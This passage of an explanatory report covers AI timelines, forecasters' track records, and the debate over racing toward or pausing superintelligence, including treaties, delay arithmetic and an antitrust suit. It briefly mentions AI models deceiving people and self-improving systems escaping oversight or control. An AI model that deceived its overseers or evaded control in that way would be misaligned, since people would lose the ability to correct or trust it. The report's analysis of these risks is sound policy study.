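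Companies can also shift the chips they already have to other uses. OpenAI increased the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents 100-fold in six months. More capable AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips, and it already helps design them.

Whether progress speeds up or stalls depends mainly on whether AI automates most research before compute growth slows. If it does, a chip shortage would come too late to prevent a software-driven speed-up, though it could still limit how far the speed-up went. If automation comes later, companies would face the hardest remaining research tasks just as compute growth, one of their main sources of progress, was slowing.

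### Which numbers are measured

The models use some well-measured inputs and others that are close to guesses.

| Input | Where the number comes from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of METR's time horizon | Tests on tasks that people have mostly timed | Doubles every 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Growth of research staff | Headcounts that include other staff | 2 to 3 times a year |
| Growth of software efficiency | Inferred from models' results and estimates of their compute | 1.5 to 10 times a year |
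| Software's share of horizon growth | A statistical estimate | 46% (31% to 71%) |
| Whether researchers can replace compute | Two readings of the same data | Easily, or not at all |
| Share of research spending that goes on running AI | No public data | Unknown |
| Rise in research effort as AI improves | A survey of Anthropic's staff | At most about 9% per index point |
| Horizon that an Automated Coder needs | The modellers' judgement | Possibly a month, possibly far longer |

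Growth in software efficiency is the most important input and the one on which estimates differ most. If research effort triples every year, r is about 0.4 when efficiency grows 1.5 times a year and about 2.1 when it grows ten times a year. These growth figures differ partly because the lower one covers only pre-training, while the higher one covers all the software.

Companies could narrow several of these gaps. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that they publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. Companies could also give randomly chosen teams extra researchers or extra compute and see which helps more. As a cheaper alternative, the economists suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and both.

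## Forecasts by experts, forecasters and company leaders, and how they have fared

Those models rely on their builders' judgement where data is missing. Most published dates for human-level AI rest almost entirely on judgement. They come from academics answering questionnaires, amateurs on prediction sites and chief executives whose companies sell AI, and these people often mean different things by "human-level AI".

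### Surveys, panels and prediction sites

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In 2023, their median forecast for when machines would outdo people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. 80,000 Hours takes this shift as a sign that ChatGPT surprised researchers as much as everyone else. More than 1,000 researchers answered the December 2024 survey. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

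Adamczewski (2024) shows in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the dates from these surveys also depend on the analyst's judgement about how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. For example, averaging everyone's probabilities for a given year limits the influence of a person who expects to wait a thousand years, while averaging their dates does not.

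The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in scored competitions. At least 264 experts and superforecasters took part in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026.

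That wave used a demanding definition of AGI, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets out. A system on public sale must beat a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

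The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying the two answers gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the odds become even only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians of separate answers do not strictly multiply. The institute also asked when most LEAP panellists would *agree* that AGI exists, so respondents had to forecast their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology.

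Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, gives much earlier dates. In February 2026 its forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year before, but in 2020 the median was 50 years away. Their definition of AGI includes general robotic skill but leaves out long projects and new scientific ideas, so a system could do most office jobs and still fail the test, or pass it without being able to do those jobs. The personal web page jdinkla lists a combined median of 2031 from Metaculus and the prediction markets Manifold and Kalshi in May 2026, with an 80% range of 2027 to 2043.

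Two groups of superforecasters have made very different forecasts using the Metaculus definition. In 2022, one group of 33 gave a 25% chance by 2048. A year later the other, Samotsvety, gave about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT came out in between, which probably explains part of the gap. Samotsvety's members had also studied AI much more closely, and may have done so because they already thought it important.

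### Dates from the companies

Shane Legg of Google DeepMind has hardly changed his forecast. In a 2023 interview, Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he expected AGI around 2028. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and thought it premature to say that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

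Legg's colleague Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has shortened his forecast considerably. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, compares two of his statements. At Davos in January, Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, including the ability to devise a new theory of physics or a new genre of art. His definition also included physical skill, and he put AGI five to ten years away. A few months later he said "2030 plus or minus a year". *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that by October he was saying two to three years.

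The latest date in Hassabis's range moved from 2036 to 2029 in nine months. If he still means by AGI what he described at Davos, that is a very large change of view. He has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. Marcus agrees with Hassabis's January forecast and expects no AGI this decade.

Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but judges it unlikely to come true.

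### The changes of mind in November 2026

METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before led several people to move their forecasts earlier. The AI Futures Project moved furthest. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the Superhuman AI Researcher, a milestone in their model, would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's own median for that milestone had been about 2030, according to the blogger Zvi in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

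METR's figures surprised the group. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive, the group's model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress 1.7 times as fast by November. The group then extended several recent trends, including staff estimates of their own productivity and the share of Anthropic's research that needs little human supervision. These projections gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When the group kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, the full model gave February 2027.

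Most of these methods start from Anthropic's own data or from METR's report on Anthropic, so an error there would shift them together, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI measured its own progress in a similar way and found only a small increase in pace. Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, because the companies had already described how fast they were moving.

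Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down, according to Zvi (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Mother Jones calls such an early date an outlier even among people who worry most about these risks.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that superintelligence had seemed at least the better part of a decade away earlier in the year. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In 2024 AI could barely solve school competition problems, but in September 2026 an OpenAI system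 solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI can prove theorems but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel accepts this but argues that it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, so one new theory can be worth more to them than many settled conjectures. AI companies mainly want to know which recipe trains a better model, and deep learning has advanced for 15 years without much new theory. AI research would then be mostly a patient search through combinations of known ideas. This is a good argument when a company can test ideas quickly on small models, but a weaker one when someone has to decide which expensive experiment should get the chips.

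Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. In a discussion with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he traces their disagreement to the chance of a software-driven intelligence explosion. Erdil puts it at 10% to 20% over the next three years, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Even so, Erdil expects AI in 2027 that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

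| Who, and when | What has to arrive | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 50% by 2047 | Grace and colleagues |
| 33 superforecasters, 2022 | Metaculus definition, including robotics | 25% by 2048 | 80,000 Hours |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | Metaculus definition | About 28% by 2030 | 80,000 Hours |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | Metaculus definition | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
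| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Beats top-tenth professionals in every non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Same as LEAP experts | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Anthropic, 2025 | "Powerful AI" | By early 2027 | Redwood Research |
| Shane Legg, September 2026 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 | CNA |
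| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | Tom's Guide |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, without a slowdown | Zvi |
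| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Patel |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Patel |

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts less so. Company leaders were mostly the only group to overestimate it, and only slightly.

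Several recent forecasts about AI were too low. In 2025 Todd joined the LEAP panel and forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. This was more bullish than most of the panel, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, also well above the panel's average, and AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

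LEAP's spring survey also asked about METR's time horizons. Experts and superforecasters expected the longest horizon at 80% success to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If it kept doubling every 131 days, the rate METR measured, it would grow from the Mythos Preview figure to eight hours in about six months.

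In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on long-term risks, and by 2025 it could score 38 of the questions. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, language models did much better than forecasters expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and superforecasters underestimated them most.

Some forecasts have been accurate, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts with scores at the end of 2025. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their one large error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%. They were forecasting only about a year ahead and had recent scores to start from.

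Hardly anyone foresaw how soon AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 were off by about 28 years. Murphy and colleagues found that the median LEAP expert gave it a 60% chance of happening by 2040, or about 4% a year if spread evenly, and it happened within about a year. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did predict it in July 2025, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

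The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable parts came true at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. By August the group's estimate was 70% to 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *AI 2027* was therefore too fast overall, but still closer than most forecasts. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the leading AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion by September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

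Other bold predictions failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists instead grew by 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), by the prediction-grading site AI Forecast Ledger. Headcount is a harsh test, since Hinton's five-year claim was about performance. The profession could grow even if AI read scans better than radiologists, because radiologists do other work and cheaper readings may lead to more scans.

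The site also marks as missed Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then. The one prediction it counts as a success is that AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The site had settled only five predictions by September, and it chooses attention-grabbing ones, so its 20% success rate can't be a fair estimate for forecasts in general. But the success concerned an exam with a marking scheme, while the failures all concerned jobs or human ability as a whole. Amodei's prediction may have been early rather than wrong, since AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026.

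An analysis of an older Metaculus tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, found much the same split, with forecasters underestimating progress on benchmarks and overestimating growth in compute, academic output and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Revenue has since exceeded forecasts. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP and employment by now.

### Why each group goes wrong

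Company leaders see the next generation of models before anyone else, but they also need to raise money. Todd suggests that what they predicted would arrive in six months tended to take six to 18. Stretching Hassabis's forecast of two to three years by the same factor gives a range of 2028 to 2035. The rule comes from short-term predictions, and nobody knows whether it holds for longer ones.

AI researchers know the technology, but publishing papers on one kind of algorithm is poor training for forecasting the whole field. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2022 expected AI to be able to write simple Python code in about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

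Superforecasters earned their reputation on political and economic events a few months or years away, where things usually change slowly. They have probably made the same mistakes Todd describes making. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose by a fixed number of points. Low scores tend to multiply instead, so a rise from 10% to 20% is as big a step as one from 2% to 4%. Someone who sees a two-point rise and expects another two points will end up with a forecast that is far too low.

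Selection affects the groups that forecast the earliest dates. People who choose to forecast AI on Metaculus tend to think AI matters. The AI Futures Project openly argues for a pause, and an early date strengthens its argument, although in December 2025 the group published a model that postponed its forecast dates by years.

Question wording can shift forecasts towards faster or slower progress. One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) argues that even the slow scenario was close to AGI, so people who expected less had no suitable answer. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. LEAP's AGI question did not include that assumption, so panellists who expect governments to slow AI down should give later dates.

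The larger difficulty is that nearly all the scored forecasts concern measurable things such as test results and revenue. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate its methods against. A forecaster whose FrontierMath prediction was years too late clearly underestimates how fast scores rise, but that suggests their AGI date is also too late only if rising scores carry over to messy work.

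LEAP's definition makes the gap especially wide, because AI must beat strong professionals in *every* non-physical occupation. A single difficult occupation could delay the date for decades after AI had mastered the rest. An expert can therefore expect benchmark scores to keep rising quickly and still answer 2050. Anthropic's forecast can be checked first, in early 2027, and the AI Futures Project's by the end of that year. LEAP's median can't be checked for more than two decades.

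## Arguments for racing, for slowing down and for being able to slow down

If superintelligence is a few years away, so are the cures it might bring and the dangers it might pose. People may want to speed up to reach the cures or slow down to avoid the dangers. Many people who work at AI companies hold a more limited view, that governments should build the means of slowing AI down now, even if nobody uses them for years.

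### The case for speed

About 170,000 people die every day, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough, whereas a person can stay safe by declining to play Russian roulette, the comparison some critics prefer.

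Bostrom's simplest calculation compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. The average person has about 40 years left. If AI could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, the average person would have about 1,400. Someone who cares only about expected years of life should then accept any chance of extinction below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, more than the current 40. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff would be 33%. Bostrom concedes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, so his later versions value extra years less the longer a life already is.

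In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones worked out how much of this case rests on wealth and how much on health. He assumed that AI raises growth in consumption from 2% to 10% a year but brings a single, immediate risk of killing everyone, then calculated the largest risk worth taking. That limit depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people who already have plenty.

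| Value of each doubling of consumption | Largest risk worth taking for faster growth alone | The same, if AI also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| About the same as the doubling before | 35% | 57% |
| Half the doubling before | 4.9% | 29% |
| A quarter of the doubling before | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Jones regards the lower two rows as closer to standard economics. In the middle row, even infinite consumption would raise the first cutoff only to 7.1%, because a very rich person gains little from more money. Longer life does not lose value in this way, so the case for taking large risks depends much more on medicine than on growth.

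Supporters of speed also argue that a country which slowed down would lose its lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that "the Chinese won't pause". In April he put the American lead at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. President Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Investors also have a stake in speed, since roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on hopes for AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

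Nobody has tested Bessent's claim about China by offering China a deal on the pace of AI development. American and Chinese officials discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The talks were about keeping the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups, and Bessent said at the time that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance".

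### The case for stopping

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". The institute says more than 70,000 people have signed. The signers don't oppose AI in general, and the institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, praises AI tools that could help to solve pressing problems.

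Their main worry is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Nobody can work out a system's goals by examining the billions of weights that training produces. Axios reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10% and says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

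In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out how a ban could work. The institute's president, Nate Soares, co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval for runs above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so companies could not train new models even of that size. The agreement would also outlaw research on more efficient algorithms, because developers could use them to train a dangerous model below the limit. People could keep using existing systems.

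Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead and creating some openings for authoritarian control. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and they point out that nuclear regulators take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They think the halt might last decades.

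Opponents of a ban mainly fear that it would last that long. Neither condition in the October statement has a deadline, and the signers did not say who would judge the consensus or how to measure public support. Bostrom warns that a pause presented as brief could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, according to Common Dreams.

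### Building the brakes first

In "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier companies asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for a deliberate slowdown. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signers don't want a pause but do want the option of one (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

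OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and more than 1,200 people signed it, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. The signers are a small share of the companies' staff. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi) quotes a count in which they made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Some employees may agree with the statement but prefer not to sign, so these percentages don't show how many support it. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list made on the first day, when 267 of the 1,134 signers were anonymous.

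Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, said he signed because he thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for a slowdown, though he does not know whether one will ever be necessary. People with very different views of the risk can accept this argument, because preparing is a small burden compared with a needless pause or one that nobody knows how to carry out.

Soares thinks the wording is too soft. He says experts disagree about whether AI has a 2% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that engineers would close a bridge if they disagreed that much about its safety. He also doubts that "security measures" and "oversight" could contain a system that improves itself. thezvi replies that vague wording was needed to get so many senior people to sign.

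On 12 September, Amodei went beyond the statement and wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026). Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026) reports that Amodei had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023 because models were too weak to act as coherent agents or deceive people in serious ways, so researchers had little to study. He now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could cut the risk substantially, if companies use the time to work on alignment.

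Chinese commentators suspect other motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had already called for a pause in June, days after it reportedly filed to sell shares. Tom's Hardware notes that Amodei's September essay also spoke of slowing China's progress and widening the American lead. *China Daily* objected that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". The essay's remarks about China weaken the proposal, because they give China a reason to refuse.

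### What a year's delay costs and what it buys

Bostrom's 97% and Jones's cutoffs apply to a choice between building advanced AI now and never building it, but hardly anyone in this dispute proposes giving it up forever. Bostrom notes that even Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. The practical question is whether to wait another year, and simple arithmetic gives a first answer.

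About 170,000 people die each day, or roughly 60 million a year, which is about 0.7% of humanity. If safe advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would allow that many deaths to happen. The delay would save the same number of lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.7 percentage points. For someone who shares Hubinger's 10% estimate of that chance, a year's delay is worthwhile if it brings the risk below 9.3%. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, the delay would have to remove 70% of it.

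Each assumption behind the 0.7 is open to challenge, and the break-even point moves a long way when one changes.

| Assumption | Fall in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent all deaths, and only people now alive count | 0.7 points |
| AI would add ten years to each life | 0.14 points |
| AI would prevent all deaths, and nine future people count for each living one | 0.07 points |
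| Waiting does not make AI any safer | No delay is justified |

In the second row, a person who dies while waiting misses ten extra years, but extinction would take 50 years from the average person, made up of the 40 they already expect and the ten that AI would add. The break-even point is therefore a fifth of 0.7, or 0.14. Slow institutions would lower it further, because if clinical trials hold cures back more than a shortage of ideas does, building AI a year later would delay the cures by less than a year.

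The last row matters most in practice, because nobody has measured how much a year's delay would improve safety, and the benefit probably depends on when the delay comes. Bostrom argues that safety research will go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, then slow down after they have found the easier fixes. He therefore recommends moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible, then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Following that advice requires being able to stop when competition is fiercest, so Bostrom's plan also needs the tools that the July signers want.

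Bostrom has a formula for the best waiting time. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence, m₁ the chance afterwards, and r the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk of extinction. It pays to wait until that risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

He sets m₀ at 2.5%, so that the average person lives another 40 years, and m₁ at 1 in 1,400. But at a constant 2.5% a year, 22% of people would die within a decade. The actual death rate is about 0.7% a year, since most people are far from old age, and at that rate about 7% would die. The table applies the formula with both the 2.5% and 0.7% rates, assuming the risk shrinks by a fifth each year.

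| Risk of extinction if launched today | Best wait at 2.5% deaths a year | Best wait at 0.7% deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 2.7 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 8.9 years |
| 50% | 7.3 years | 13 years |

The answer for people now alive lies between the two columns and nearer the second, because their death rate will rise as they age. Bostrom's conclusion that the best delays are usually modest still holds after this change, but his choice of death rate makes them several years too short. With either death rate, the formula also favours launching at once when safety improves very slowly, for example when a 20% risk shrinks by only a fiftieth each year.

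People's interests conflict in ways these calculations don't show. An 85-year-old with cancer has much less to lose from a gamble than a healthy student. Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to gain most from an early launch, and Jones likewise finds that people on low incomes should accept more risk in return for growth.

Counting future people would change the answer more than anything else. In the table of break-even points, including nine of them for each living person reduces the threshold tenfold, and someone who expects a million would accept a very long delay for a tiny gain in safety. Bostrom leaves them out on purpose. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he cautioned that finding the best date, all things considered, would require including factors the paper omits.

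Counting future people does not always favour waiting, though. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the danger from AI against the other threats humanity faces while it waits, and finds that accepting an AI risk of a few percent can be rational. When Jones gave the future more weight and assumed that AI halves death rates, the acceptable risk rose from about 30% to 91%. This is because refusing AI in his model means refusing it for good, so every later generation lives a shorter life. He notes that it may be better to delay until the risk can fall no further, but his model doesn't include that option.

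Governments would also struggle to act on the far future. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that the case for protecting future generations, taken at full strength, would justify extreme sacrifices that no democracy could ask of its citizens. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) reaches a similar result. Americans typically value a life at about $10 million in decisions about risk, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. In most of his scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk, even with no weight on future generations. Supporters of speed could accept that conclusion, because safety spending need not delay AI development.

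### Why rivals keep racing

A company or a country might agree that everyone should slow down and still refuse to go first. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the table, two rivals each choose whether to slow down or race, and a higher number means a better result. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters at first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
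| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whether B slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). B reasons in the same way, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down.

Verification with a penalty helps where a promise alone does not, since each side still gains a point by breaking a promise. Suppose that inspectors, or technical checks on data centres, catch a cheat half the time, and that a caught cheat loses three points. Cheating against a rival who keeps the agreement is then worth 2.5 on average, less than the 3 for keeping it. Anthropic likewise argued in June that a pause by one company would only change who leads, and that a joint pause would need several leading companies in different countries, each able to check on the others (Quartz, 2026).

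Even with inspections, racing remains the better reply to a rival who races, so each side must be confident enough that the other will comply. With the numbers in the table, A should slow down if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do so. Bessent says that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead. On that view, slowing down alone might be worth −10 to the United States instead of 1, and the United States would need to be 96% sure that China would comply. People who think like Bessent can therefore accept a slowdown in principle and still reject any agreement that leaves more than slight doubt about China's compliance.

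Soares would change different payoffs in the dilemma. If whoever builds superintelligence first loses control of it, nobody gains, including the winner of the race. Racing while the other side slows down is then worse than slowing down together, so anyone who believes this no longer faces a dilemma. Much of the disagreement about whether the race can be stopped is therefore about how dangerous winning would be. Scientific evidence on that danger could change governments' choices even without a treaty.

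Real companies also have more than two options. A leader can slow down for as long as its lead lasts, as Anthropic did in November when it delayed a training run by about six weeks. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But such a pause is short. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could gain around six months by pausing alone, and that a pause by the United States and China without worldwide enforcement would last a couple of years before another country caught up.

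### Chips that pile up during a pause

If companies stopped training larger models but chip factories kept working and researchers kept improving algorithms, the first training run after the pause could be far larger than the last one before it. With the world's compute tripling each year, there would be nine times as much of it after a two-year pause, and AI might then advance in months as much as it otherwise would have in years. Bostrom adds that society would have missed the chance to get used to the systems in between.

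Restricting algorithm research, as Scher and colleagues propose, would deal with part of this problem. Their proposal would also track chips, but companies could still buy them to run existing models, so the hardware would keep accumulating. If the agreement then collapsed, the jump would follow. A gradual slowdown carries less of this risk than a halt, because companies keep training larger models and learning from them. A pause might also reduce demand for chips and slow their production, though nobody knows by how much.

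Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it mattered. A pause with an exemption for national security could move the most advanced work into military projects that the public knows little about. Both dangers depend on how governments design a pause, which strengthens the case for working out the details in advance.

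### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law, which forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict competition, and that a slowdown makes paid subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) explains that they object to a joint "shortcut", but not to a company slowing down by itself.

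The plaintiffs have to show that an agreement exists. Their evidence includes the July statement by employees and the September replies in which Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei on the same day. The July statement looks weak, because its signers were asking the government to act, and American courts generally protect joint appeals to government. The September replies are closer to a deal among competitors, although agreeing that the industry should slow down is different from agreeing on how much each company will slow.

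If the court finds that the companies made an agreement, their good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap work would be dangerous. A rule imposed by the government would avoid this problem. Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies need not wait for one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

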